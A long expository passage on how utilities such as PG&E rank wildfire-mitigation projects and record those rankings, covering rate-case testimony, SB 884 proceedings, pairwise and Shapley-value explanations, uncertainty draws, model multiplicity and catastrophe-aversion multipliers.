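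The testimony also has a historical comparison, which is weaker evidence. From 2020 to 2026, for each 1 percent of wildfire risk removed, PG&E spent about $425 million when it buried lines and about $144 million when it insulated them. Borden calls this a 295 percent premium, but burying cost 2.95 times as much, which is a 195 percent premium. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of location, because PG&E buried many lines that its own model ranked low. Some of the gap would have remained if PG&E had chosen better locations, though probably not all of it.

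Borden also objects to the order of the steps. The 307 miles come from the average yearly mileage that the commission approved in the previous rate case, not from a new comparison of measures. If a company sets the mileage first, it can consider cheaper measures only for the remaining work.

According to Borden, PG&E mainly answers that burying a line removes more risk than insulating it and spares customers the outages that come with shutoffs and fast settings. PG&E also filed a written rebuttal, and CPUC's *PG&E's 2027 General Rate Case Hearings Electronic Exhibit List* (2026) lists the attachments on this chapter as a separate volume. In the rebuttal, PG&E identified an error in Borden's costs for overhead work, which Borden corrected without changing the recommendations.

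At the hearing, Ash said PG&E wants to prioritize eliminating the risk because a wildfire can devastate a community. Ash described the purpose of the tree's 50 percent threshold as "a relative buffer" between the ratio for burying and the ratios for measures that remove less risk. Another PG&E witness, Yumi Oum, said ordinary benefit-cost ratios undervalue rare catastrophes because they leave out people's aversion to extreme losses. PG&E's models therefore give such losses extra weight.

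Preferring the measure that removes more risk is defensible, and the table shows why a ratio alone can mislead. The buffer is harder to defend if the ratios already include the extra weight for catastrophes, since PG&E would then be counting the same caution twice. A reviewer would also need to know why the company chose 50 percent rather than 20, and the exact wording of the rule, because different rules could be logged as "50 percent threshold". For example, burying a line might have a ratio of 4 and insulating it a ratio of 7. If the rule is to bury whenever the ratio is at least half that of the best alternative, the company buries the line, because 4 is more than 3.5. If the rule is to bury unless an alternative's ratio is more than 50 percent higher, the company insulates it, because 7 is more than 6.

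The commission settles a dispute like this in its written order, not through cross-examination. It has also been dealing with the same issue in a proceeding on the ten-year undergrounding plans that utilities can file under a state law, Senate Bill 884. *California utilities score regulatory victory in wildfire resilience fight* (Baustin, 2025) reported that the commission dropped a cost-benefit ratio from its draft rules on which lines could go underground, after criticism from utilities. According to the CPUC, a resolution called SPD-37 then left the method of calculating the ratio to a later case. TURN says SPD-37 also adopted one of its proposals, under which utilities must explain the need for any part of a project that extends beyond the high fire-threat area. This is in effect a rule for recording how projects are defined.

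In the later case, TURN asked the utilities whether their workpapers would allow others to calculate the ratios of alternatives such as insulated wire and shutoffs. PG&E's reply describes a common method for all the companies, which starts by subtracting the value of the risk after the work from its value before. That is enough to compare burying a line with leaving it alone, but comparing burial with insulated wire requires the same calculation for insulated wire.

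The return on burying a power line can depend heavily on the alternative it is compared with. T&D World's *PG&E Files 10-Year Plan for Electrical Undergrounding in High Wildfire-Risk Areas* reports PG&E's estimate that burying 5,000 miles would bring benefits of $117 billion, more than ten times the investment. PG&E says its analysis also considers how burying compares with other measures. For segment A, burying returns $2.45 per dollar compared with doing nothing. Compared with insulated wire, it costs $30.7 million more and adds $31 million in benefits, or about $1.01 per extra dollar.

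PG&E says a proposed commission decision on Senate Bill 884 could significantly scale back its plans to bury power lines in areas of high fire risk, according to CBS News' *Proposed SB 884 implementation would reduce undergrounding of powerlines, PG&E says* (2026). T&D World's *PG&E Completes 1,500 Miles of Power Line Undergrounding in High Fire-Risk Areas* (2026) reports that the decision, if adopted, would cut the eligible miles in PG&E's plan from 5,000 to about 1,100. That would remove about 3,900 miles from the candidate set. The commission has already changed its draft rules once, so a utility's log should name the version it applied and the date.

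### Six questions for a record

Chernov tested what a record gains by including the rejected options, using the ten decisions that Chernov had re-derived from stored records. Each decision concerned Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and offered one setup that complied with a published rule and one that didn't. Chernov compared records that included the rejected options with an ordinary log from a checker that receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it, and asked which of six auditor's questions each could answer by itself.

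| Question | Decision record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the request go through? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did the system use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone work out the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

The score was six to two, but the test covered only ten decisions, and Chernov built the system, chose the questions and is the paper's only author. The log's failures follow from its design, since a checker that sees one proposal has no alternatives to write down. The test also left out ranking, the step that matters most to a utility. It does show that a log can give a good reason for a rejection and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether a better option was available. A utility's project files can easily have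 the same gap, with a memo on why each project was rejected but no list of what it competed against.

The prototype did not record conditions at the time of the decision, and it recorded the version of each rule only inside an error message. For a utility, those conditions might be that year's budget or the number of crews available.

Chernov's work on the rules may be more useful to a utility than the score. The first version of the Brain API could store a rule only as a comparison between one field and one value, such as "cost below $30 million". That format could express 3 of the 49 real policies in the Kubernetes collection, because most of them apply to every item in a group. After Chernov extended the format, it could express 28. Utility rules often apply to every item in a group too, for example "no span of the project may cross protected habitat". A form with one box for a limit can't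 hold such a rule, so the log should keep the rule's full text or the code that applied it.

### Options nobody thought of

A log cannot contain an option that nobody thought of, and counting the removed options won't reveal it, because the count includes only options that somebody listed.

Some options get left out because they involve more than one department. Borden calculates that PG&E's request comes to more than $126,000 for each customer on the planned lines who faces possible shutoffs, while a home battery costs $10,000 to $20,000. Insulated wire plus batteries could therefore be a serious alternative to burying some lines. At the hearing, Ash named overhead hardening, burying and remote grids (small local systems that can replace a long line) as measures that get a ratio. PG&E offers batteries through its customer programmes, so a planner working down a list of hardening measures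 could miss the combination even though the company offers both parts.

Other measures don't exist yet or are too new to trust. Borden mentions a device called a rapid earth fault current limiter, which could make overhead lines even safer. A reviewer in 2035 should not blame a utility for leaving it out of a 2021 comparison if nobody could have relied on it then, so the list of measures needs a date, as the model and the data do.

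A utility can log its search for options. The record can name the people who drew up the list, the departments and outside groups they asked, and the measures other utilities were using at the time. It should also include every suggestion received, with the date and the reply, whether or not the sender had a formal right to make it. In a prudence review, the company is accountable for what it should have known. If an inspector emails in 2027 to suggest moving a line from a ridge to the valley road, and the ridge burns in 2030, the company may have had good reasons to refuse, but it can't claim that nobody had thought of moving the line.

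## Explaining why one option ranked above another

Once the record lists every option, anyone can pick two and ask why one ranked above the other. A pairwise explanation answers that question. A list of the factors behind one option's high score is easier to produce but often doesn't answer it.

Segment A has a total risk of 1.00 and segment B has 0.81. Suppose the average segment on the network has a consequence of 20. A's consequence is 100, so a utility that compares A with the average will give the harm from a fire as its top reason for A's rank. That reason is accurate, but B's consequence is 90, so people near B who ask why A went first would get a reason that applies almost equally to their own line.

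*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) starts from the observation that a ranking depends only on the differences between scores. If a score is a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options' values to the gap between their scores. Even an input with a large weight contributes nothing when the two values are equal.

### Splitting a product

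PG&E's risk score is a product, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. To compare the two segments, an analyst can divide A's value for each factor by B's and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. A positive result means that factor favours A.

| | A | B | A ÷ B | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(outage) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.667 | −0.405 |
| p(ignition given outage) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.667 | +0.511 |
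| Consequence | 100 | 90 | 1.111 | +0.105 |
| Total risk | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.235 | +0.211 |

The first three logarithms add up to the fourth. A ranks above B mainly because an outage on A is more likely to start a fire. B has more outages, which offsets most of that effect, and the difference in harm adds slightly to A's lead. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking, because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

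The same method explains the ranking by risk per mile, where B comes first. A is 10 miles long and B is 6, so length adds ln(6/10) = −0.511 and the total becomes −0.300. A's extra length happens to cancel its higher chance of ignition exactly, so B is ahead because of its outages.

Without logarithms, the split is ambiguous. One could divide the plain difference in total risk, 0.19, by starting from B's numbers and replacing them with A's one at a time, but the result would depend on which number was replaced first.

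| | Outage first, then ignition, then consequence | Consequence first, then ignition, then outage |
|---|---|---|
| p(outage) | −0.27 | −0.50 |
| p(ignition given outage) | +0.36 | +0.60 |
| Consequence | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Total | +0.19 | +0.19 |

The arithmetic in both columns is correct. Cheng proves that the order stops mattering only when the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input. The logarithm of a product has that form, which is the main reason to prefer it here.

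The way a utility groups the factors still affects the explanation. PG&E also writes its formula with only two parts, the probability of ignition and the consequence. In that version, A's probability is 0.010 and B's is 0.009, so the logarithm of their ratio is +0.105, the same as for consequence. Consequence then accounts for half of A's lead, although it was the smallest of the three terms in the first table. A record should therefore name the factors as well as their contributions.

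A whole segment's score is also a sum over its equipment and pixels, and the averages can hide why one segment ranks higher. Suppose a fallen wire has a 0.07 chance of starting a fire on either line, and any other outage has a 0.02 chance. A expects 0.12 fallen wires and 0.08 other outages in a season, while B expects 0.06 and 0.24. These figures produce the averages in the table, 0.05 for A and 0.03 for B. A's average is higher because it expects more fallen wires and fewer other outages, even though each type of outage is equally likely to start a fire on both lines.

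When a risk score is a sum, subtracting one option's terms from the other's explains the difference exactly. Fallen wires contribute 0.84 to A's risk and 0.38 to B's, a difference of 0.46. Other outages contribute 0.27 more to B's risk than to A's, so A's total is 0.19 higher. An engineer can do more with this breakdown, since stronger wire would deal with A's problem and perhaps not with B's.

### The change that would reverse the order

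A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different result. A would fall below B on total risk if its chance of ignition dropped from 0.05 to under 0.0405, because 0.20 × 0.0405 × 100 = 0.81, which is B's total risk. The same would happen if only A's outage probability dropped below 0.162, or only its consequence dropped below 81.

Each of these is a drop of 19 percent, because when a score is a product, the same percentage drop in any factor lowers it equally. The flip points therefore can't show which factor mattered most, but they do show how large a mistake would have to be to change the order. In the fallen-wires example, B would overtake A if engineers found that about a third of the fallen wires expected on A belonged in the other category. PG&E's analysts reclassified old outages while building version 4, so a correction of this kind is realistic.

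Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, treat the question "Why is item A ranked higher than item B?" as a counterfactual. They work with recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on a person's past choices. Their program learns which items to delete from that person's history so that B overtakes A. The list of deleted items is the explanation. It should be as short as possible, and the order must reverse when the system runs again on the shortened history.

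Both requirements make sense for a utility, and the first is easy to check by replay. The method would need changes, because a film can simply be deleted from someone's history, but a pole always has an age. A utility would have to state which values it allows an input to take, such as the age of a new pole or the age in a corrected record.

### When the model has no formula

The outage probabilities come from models such as XGBoost, and nobody can tell by inspecting such a model why it predicted 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. The usual tool for explaining these predictions is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it into a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs.

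Suppose the model uses two inputs, the age of the poles and the number of trees per 100 metres of line, and that after training it behaves like age × trees ÷ 1,000. A has 50-year-old poles and 4 trees, which gives 0.20. B has 25-year-old poles and 12 trees, which gives 0.30. The task is to decide how much of the 0.10 difference to attribute to each input.

- Start from A and change the trees first. The prediction rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Changing the age then brings it down to 0.30. Trees get +0.40 and age gets −0.30.
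- Start from A and change the age first. The prediction falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Changing the trees then raises it to 0.30. Age gets −0.10 and trees get +0.20.

A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. Trees contribute +0.30 and age contributes −0.20, which add up to the 0.10 difference. B has more predicted outages because of its trees, and its newer poles offset two thirds of that effect.

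With n inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

S is a set of inputs that have already changed, f(S) is the prediction at that point, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before input i. A model with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ such sets, so software needs shortcuts. TreeSHAP is an exact shortcut for decision trees. For other models, software usually estimates the values from a sample, so two runs can differ slightly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that Shapley values are the only attributions that combine four properties, including that the contributions add up to the total.

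### Compared with what?

Most SHAP explanations compare one item with a baseline, such as the average item in the data. To explain why segment B ranks above segment A, a utility might explain each score separately and subtract one list of feature contributions from the other. The result can change with the baseline, even when the model and both segments stay the same.

| Method | Trees | Pole age | Total |
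|---|---|---|---|
| Compare B directly with A | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Explain each against an average segment (40-year-old poles, 5 trees), then subtract | +0.27 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Explain each against a new line with no trees, then subtract | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

According to the last row, B's poles raise its predicted outages above A's, although they are half as old as A's. The calculation is correct, but it compares each line with a new line in open country, whereas the residents asked why one line ranked above the other. Cheng therefore recommends applying the method to the difference between the two scores.

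*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) presents software that explains why one item ranked above another. It explains one item using the other as the baseline, so the baseline changes with each pair. In its ranking of American computer science departments, Georgia Tech is one place above Stanford, although Stanford has higher publication counts in three of the four research areas. The pairwise explanation attributes Georgia Tech's lead to the fourth area, computer systems. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) introduced an earlier method for explaining models that learn directly from people's choices between two items.

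The factor that contributes most to an item's score can also differ from the one that contributes most to its rank. For Texas A&M's department, interdisciplinary research contributed most to the score, but systems research contributed most to the position in the list. A higher score changes an item's rank only if it passes another item's score. A utility that explains why a project received money should therefore explain the project's position relative to the budget cutoff, since a 0.05 change in score may affect funding there but make no difference near the top.

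Explanations of text models also depend on the baseline. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) examines a model that rated the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Two common baselines rank "confusing" and "fun" highest, but the ranking the paper treats as faithful to the model puts "fun" last.

### Inputs that move together

When inputs are correlated, someone must choose how to attribute a score to them, and more data does not remove that choice. Suppose half of a utility's poles are old and made of untreated wood, and the other half are new and treated. The model uses only age. It predicts 0.10 failures for an old pole and 0.02 for a new one, an average of 0.06. The utility wants to explain why an old pole scores 0.04 above the average.

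The interventional variant of the Shapley value is calculated by changing each input independently of the others. Changing the type of wood doesn't affect the prediction, so age gets the whole 0.04. The conditional variant also counts what each input implies about the others. An untreated pole must be old, so wood and age get 0.02 each.

A reviewer who wants to know which inputs the model used should ask for the interventional version. The conditional version gives credit to an input the model never used, which could mislead someone looking for a fault in the software. But the interventional version feeds the model combinations that don't exist on this network, such as an old treated pole, and the model has learned nothing reliable about them.

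Neither version can separate the effect of age from the effect of wood on real poles. If the utility retrained the model, it might use wood instead of age and predict equally well. The list of reasons would then change completely, even though the predictions and the poles had not. Age, wood, soil and location are all partly related in a real network, so it would be sensible to report closely related inputs as one group.

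### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues started this research in 2022, when they compared explanation methods on the same models and named the conflicts they found the disagreement problem. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods list the inputs in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the practitioners in the 2022 study had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

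Part of this disagreement comes from comparing unlike things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a sequence of checks before anyone calls two explanations contradictory:

- Confirm that both explain the same output, with the inputs divided up in the same way.
- Compare the baselines and the variants, since an interventional and a conditional explanation should differ.
- Measure how much error each method's shortcut introduces, by running it again with more samples.
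- Only if all of these match, report a real disagreement.

If two experts in a rate case present different charts for the same segment, they could probably settle much of their dispute this way. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that the remaining disagreements are useful information about a model.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the explanation method, SHAP, fixed and changed the model. The experiment trained four tree-based models, including XGBoost, and one logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, on each of 24 public datasets from fields such as healthcare, finance and engineering. The comparison used only cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer, about 68 percent of the total. Across 93,510 comparisons, two models' explanations had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4 percent, and their top three inputs differed in 76.8 percent.

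The average correlation depended on the type of model: it was 0.68 for pairs of tree models and 0.42 for a tree model paired with logistic regression. In a dataset from American courts, for people whom both kinds of model rated as likely to reoffend, the main reason given was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

The study doesn't fully apply to utilities, which rank options by probability. Two models can both answer "yes" while giving quite different probabilities, so some of these pairs might have produced different rankings. One follow-up test also seems weaker than its result suggests. It trained XGBoost twice with different random seeds and found a correlation of 1.000, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models were probably identical.

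The practical suggestion, which is to train several models and average the correlations between their explanations of one case, is better supported. When Thackshanaramana did this and the average was above 0.7, the explanation agreed with another model's explanation 89 percent of the time. When the average was below 0.5, it agreed only 34 percent of the time. A utility usually tries several models before choosing one. If it keeps them, it can run this check on a disputed segment and attach a warning where the reasons depend on the choice of model. The thresholds come from those 24 datasets, so a utility would have to find its own.

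### Choosing a flattering explanation

If many explanations are defensible, a company can pick the one it likes best. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that a small change in how data is recorded can change the explanation. They used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and changed only how the data recorded age. For one person, age was the most important input, with a SHAP weight of 0.99. When they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and kept the same model, its weight fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place.

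Hwang and colleagues also wrote a program that searched for the age ranges that would best hide the influence of age, again without changing the model. At least 88 percent of the disguised explanations still added up to the model's actual decision, so a reviewer who checked only the totals would have found most of them in order. Many analysts routinely group ages for good reasons, so the manipulation is hard to call out. A utility could group the ages of its poles in the same way, making age seem to matter less on the lines where it had put off replacement. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover these data choices. For a utility, that means recording how both the model and the explanation software grouped each input.

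Counterfactuals leave even more room to choose a convenient explanation, because each one is true. A utility that wants to avoid blame could tell people near line A that their line would have ranked lower if fewer houses stood downwind. It could leave out that the line would also have ranked lower with newer wire, which is the only one of the two factors it controls.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking. In one of their examples, a company says it always reports the explanation that changes the fewest inputs, but it also avoids any explanation that mentions sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor has the company's code, model and stated rule. The auditor finds nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the explanations reported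 for the first hundred cases break the stated rule.

At that rate, an auditor who checks ten cases at random has about a 43 percent chance of seeing no violation, and must check 36 to bring that chance below 5 percent. These figures assume the company stated its rule before it saw the results. If it chose the rule afterwards, it could have looked for one that fit the explanations it wanted to give.

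Hinns and colleagues also ran the method many times with different random seeds, with and without the hidden restriction. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted version did better on the measure that should have exposed it. They conclude that fixed procedures and reproducible results protect people better than attempts to detect selection later.

A utility can follow that advice with little effort by publishing its method along with the ranking and calculating the explanation for any pair on request. The published method would include the baseline, the variant, the grouping of inputs and the rule for choosing a counterfactual. Storing every explanation would be impractical, because a ranking of 11,800 segments contains nearly 70 million pairs. An intervenor who has the model can run the same calculation. If the rule is to give the flip point of every factor, the company cannot choose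 which counterfactuals to present.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions should rely on models people can read, such as a short table of points, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. If a utility scored pipes by giving points for age, material and past breaks, it could explain why one pipe ranked above another by subtracting their points. Nobody would have to choose a baseline, and two experts would get the same answer.

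Simple models also limit what a company can plausibly claim, as Hinns and colleagues point out. If the score is a weighted sum, trees near a line either always raise its score or always lower it. A utility would therefore contradict itself if it told one town that trees had raised its line's rank and another town that trees had lowered its line's rank. With a more flexible model, both statements could be true.

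A simple model may predict less well. Across Thackshanaramana's datasets, XGBoost was right in 82.7 percent of cases on average and logistic regression in 79.2 percent. Those 35 extra correct answers per thousand would matter if each mistake led to a fire. But the models ran on their default settings, so tuning the simple one might have narrowed the gap, and an average over so many fields is weak evidence about power lines. PG&E's overview of version 4 includes no test of a simple formula on the same outages. A regulator could ask the utility to fit a points table to the same snapshot and count how many of the next season's outages fell on the riskiest tenth of lines under each model.

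Existing systems are another obstacle. Retail banks have long used simple scorecards, partly because they are easier to govern. But a utility with an approved model, trained staff and a vendor contract can't switch to a simpler one in one planning round. Replacing the outage models with readable ones would also leave the fire simulations unchanged. PG&E's model is already partly readable, since its top level is a multiplication. A utility could start by simplifying the parts that most often decide close comparisons.

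People can misunderstand a ranking even when its formula is readable, so they also need a comparison between two options. Pliatsika and colleagues score college applicants as 0.4 × grades + 0.4 × test result + 0.2 × essay. Ranking the same applicants by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, because the strong applicants have similar totals for grades and tests. The essay therefore determines who gets an interview, even though it has the smallest weight. Similarly, a town that learns that its utility gives outages a weight of only 10 percent could wrongly conclude that outages hardly affect the list.

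### Reasons in the model and reasons in the ground

A faithful explanation reports what produced the score, even if the model's reason was a bad one. If inspectors visit the poles that worry them most, a model trained on the records will learn that recently inspected poles fail more often. The explanation "this pole ranks higher because of its recent inspections" is then faithful. The counterfactual "without the inspections it would rank lower" is also true of the model, but cancelling inspections would not make the poles safer.

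To decide what to repair, an engineer needs evidence that changing something on the line changes the number of failures, such as a comparison of similar lines with and without new wire. An attribution doesn't provide that evidence, but it is still useful because a strange reason is a sign that something is wrong with the model or its data.

The people affected also need reasons that lie outside the model. Huynh and colleagues note that a model is usually one part of a longer process, and that knowing which input drove its output is unlikely to help a layperson understand the decision. In their school example, parents want to know why their child missed the first choice, which depends on each school's admission criteria and the child's circumstances. Their template sentences can state such facts without a language model writing the reasons. For people beside segment K, the decisive fact was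 the four-year federal permit, which no analysis of the risk model would have revealed.

There is less evidence on whether explanations help reviewers find errors. Pliatsika and colleagues report that theirs helped people interpret a ranking in a usability study, but someone can understand a ranking without noticing that it rests on a wrong value. A list of each factor's contribution alone would probably not have exposed the mistake about the water main in Mill Street. If the company had told residents that Park Road ranked higher partly because of pipe material, they would have had no reason to object. If the explanation had also shown the values, "Mill Street: ductile iron, 1988", the crew that had dug up a cast-iron pipe there the previous autumn could have corrected the record.

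## Recording how sure the ranking was

An explanation of why segment A ranks above segment B doesn't account for error in their scores. Both scores are estimates, and A's lead may be smaller than the error in either one. The common way to report this error is a range around each score, but a reviewer with only the two ranges can't work out how likely the order is to be right.

### The same ranges, different answers

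Segment A has a total risk of 1.00 and B has 0.81. Suppose the error in the natural logarithm of each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the true risk is within a factor of about 1.65 of the score roughly two-thirds of the time. The 95 percent range is 0.38 to 2.66 for A and 0.30 to 2.16 for B. These ranges overlap almost completely, so most readers would conclude that the order is close to a coin toss.

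It may or may not be, depending on how far the two errors move together. In logarithms A leads by 0.211, and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of

0.5 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, dividing the lead by this figure gives the probability that A really is the riskier line.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the lead's error | Lead ÷ standard deviation | Probability that A is riskier |
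|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.316 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 2.98 | 0.999 |

The ranges around the two scores are identical in all three rows. The errors in the two scores are probably somewhat correlated, because PG&E estimates the consequence for every line with the same fire simulations and the same value function. If the simulations understate fires in high wind by half, they do so for both lines, and their order stays the same.

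B leads on risk per mile by 0.300. The line lengths are known, so the errors are the same as for total risk. With a correlation of 0.8, B is riskier per mile with a probability of 0.83, while A has the higher total risk with a probability of 0.75. A record of "75 percent sure" therefore also has to name the measure.

### Keeping whole draws

To preserve the correlation, the modeller has to store joint draws. A draw is one complete set of scores that the model could plausibly have produced, with every segment scored under the same assumptions. In the invented draws below, the two lines share one error and each also has its own. The scores are 1.00 for one line and 0.81 for the other, each multiplied by the shared error and that line's own error.

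| Draw | Shared error | A's own error | B's own error | A | B | Riskier line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.09 | A |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | B |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.89 | A |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.58 | A |

A comes first in three of the four draws, or 75 percent. If the company keeps the four values for A and the four for B but not which values came from the same draw, a reviewer can only compare every A value with every B value. A comes first in 10 of those 16 comparisons, or 62.5 percent. Recording separate ranges for A and B also loses the pairing.

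A thousand draws for 11,800 segments take up about 94 megabytes and estimate a probability near 0.75 to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough. The company could instead store the probability of each order, but that would take about 560 megabytes for nearly 70 million pairs and answer fewer questions. Only the draws show how often a particular segment finished above the budget cutoff, or how much risk the company would have left in place by choosing the wrong line. In draw 2, choosing A over B leaves 0.10 more risk in place. In the other three, choosing B over A leaves 0.56, 0.31 and 0.22 more. A is therefore the better choice, even though it is sometimes the wrong one. A probability of 0.62 would not make choosing A imprudent either, but managers would have had only a weak reason from the model to prefer A, and other evidence could reasonably have changed their decision.

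### Where the draws come from

One source of uncertainty is the training data. In bootstrap resampling, the modeller builds a new training set by picking past records at random, putting each one back before picking the next, then retrains the model and uses it to score the whole network. Each repeat gives one draw. A single storm can cause hundreds of outages, so it is safer to pick whole seasons than single outages. With eight seasons, any particular one is missing from about a third of the samples ((7/8)⁸ = 0.34), so if the ranking depends heavily on one windy autumn, it will change noticeably in the draws that leave that autumn out.

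The record should include the seed, the seasons in each sample and all the scores. Resampling can't reveal a mistake that every season shares, such as an outage cause that crews have always recorded wrongly. It also doesn't change the vendor's fire simulations.

An ensemble is a group of models of different types, or with different settings, trained on the same data. If four models out of five rank A first, that does not make it 80 percent certain that A belongs first, because the models can share a mistake learned from that data and because somebody chose which five to include. The utility should store each model's file, scores and test results, including those of any model the team dropped and the reason for dropping it.

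Simulation starts from the inputs instead. The modeller gives each doubtful input a spread of possible values, then repeatedly picks a random value for each and runs the model. Here too, the result depends on how the inputs vary together. In an earlier example, 40 of A's 250 poles had no recorded age, and each pole that turned out to be old added 0.002 to A's expected outages. A overtakes B on risk per mile if at least 36 of the 40 are old. Suppose each pole has an even chance of being old. If the ages are independent, the chance of 36 or more is about one in ten million. If one crew put up all 40 poles in the same year, it is one in two. The record therefore has to include the assumed spreads and the links between inputs, as well as the random seed and the results. The simulation doesn't account for errors in inputs that nobody marked as doubtful or in the formula itself.

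A modeller can turn draws from any source into ranges for ranks, for example "between 30th and 90th in 95 percent of draws". These are easier to explain to a town than an error in log risk, but they bring back the original problem, because two segments can both range from 30th to 90th while one outranks the other in every draw. Ranges also don't show how luck affects the top of the list. The segment ranked first out of thousands probably got there partly because its error raised its score, so its true risk tends to be lower than its score. The utility should store each segment's rank in each draw, from which anyone can calculate the range.

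Probabilities like these can be wrong too, and a utility can partly test them. In the pairs of lines where the model gave 75 percent, the line ranked higher should have more outages about three quarters of the time, allowing for chance in the counts. One season of outages is enough to start. Large fires are far too rare for the same test, so nobody is likely to check the consequence part this way within a planner's career.

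### Equally good models, different lists

Several models can predict equally well but rank the cases differently. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and researchers also call it model multiplicity. Suppose two models each list the 100 pipes they rate most likely to fail, and each list includes 30 of the 50 pipes that fail the next year. The models did equally well on that test, but if their lists share only 60 pipes, the choice of model decides which other 40 pipes are replaced.

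Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured the effect in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using American court records on reoffending. A model 1 percent less accurate than the best one gave the opposite answer for more than 17 percent of people. For 44 percent of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin a court used. In Thackshanaramana's experiment, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in nearly a third of cases, though some of that disagreement arose because the models were not equally accurate. Both experiments concern yes-or-no answers rather than rankings, but a budget cutoff turns a ranking into yes-or-no answers.

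Resampling one model doesn't reveal this, because every retrained copy has the same form. The team should keep every candidate model that came close to the best, along with its ranking. It should also keep the rule for choosing among these models, and write that rule before anyone sees the rankings. As with the near-optimal plans, a project that makes the cutoff under all of these models has the strongest case.

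### Choices that no probability covers

More data could, in principle, shrink the errors discussed so far, but it would not settle how much worse one fire that kills 80 people is than 80 fires that kill one person each. People disagree about that for reasons unrelated to measurement, and the answer can change the order of the ranking.

Suppose a line in a valley has a 2 percent chance each year of starting a $50 million fire, an expected loss of $1.0 million. A line on a ridge has a 0.02 percent chance of starting a $4 billion fire, an expected loss of $0.8 million. The valley line ranks first, but the ridge line would rank first if the utility multiplied the losses from the very large fire by more than 1.25 to reflect people's aversion to catastrophe.

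California's utilities do apply a multiplier to large events. The Public Advocates Office (2026), which represents customers before the state commission, calculates that PG&E's multiplier approaches 7.5 for very large events, while that of San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) has no upper limit and could easily exceed 20. PG&E infers its multiplier from insurance and catastrophe-bond markets, and SDG&E adapts research on attitudes to accidents with many deaths. The office argues that neither method measures what Californians would pay to avoid wildfires, and that SDG&E's customers are unlikely to be so much more averse to large fires than PG&E's.

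The utilities defend the practice by comparing 7,000 people who each cut a finger while cooking with neighbours who suffer serious injuries in an explosion. They argue that the expected harm may be similar, but the public minds the explosion more. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), an intervenor from Ramona in southern California, replies that it would also be a major scandal if faulty utility equipment sent 7,000 people to the emergency room. It also cites a review of many studies that reached no firm conclusion on whether people are averse to catastrophes in this sense. Both arguments have some merit, but neither provides a number.

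So the record should state the multiplier, who chose it and the value at which the order flips, which is 1.25 in the example. It should also include the ranking with no multiplier. The alliance wants the rules to require any utility that scales its risks to also submit the set of projects it would choose without scaling, and to let the commission approve either set. The Public Advocates Office would go further and base decisions on unscaled figures until the state has a common method.

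In March 2026, PG&E could not easily supply the comparison between scaled and unscaled benefit-cost ratios. *SB-884 Resolution SPD-37 Joint IOU* (2026), which contains answers from PG&E, Southern California Edison and SDG&E to the Public Advocates Office, shows that the other two companies had both ratios for all projects in their fire-threat areas. PG&E kept no unscaled ratios in its system of record. Calculating them for its whole network would take more than 11,000 new project-level calculations, which it called unduly burdensome, though it expected to have them for eligible projects by the time it filed its undergrounding plan. If a model stores the losses before it applies the multiplier, producing the unscaled ratios should take little more than another run with the multiplier set to 1, so the burden suggests that PG&E's records didn't make this easy.

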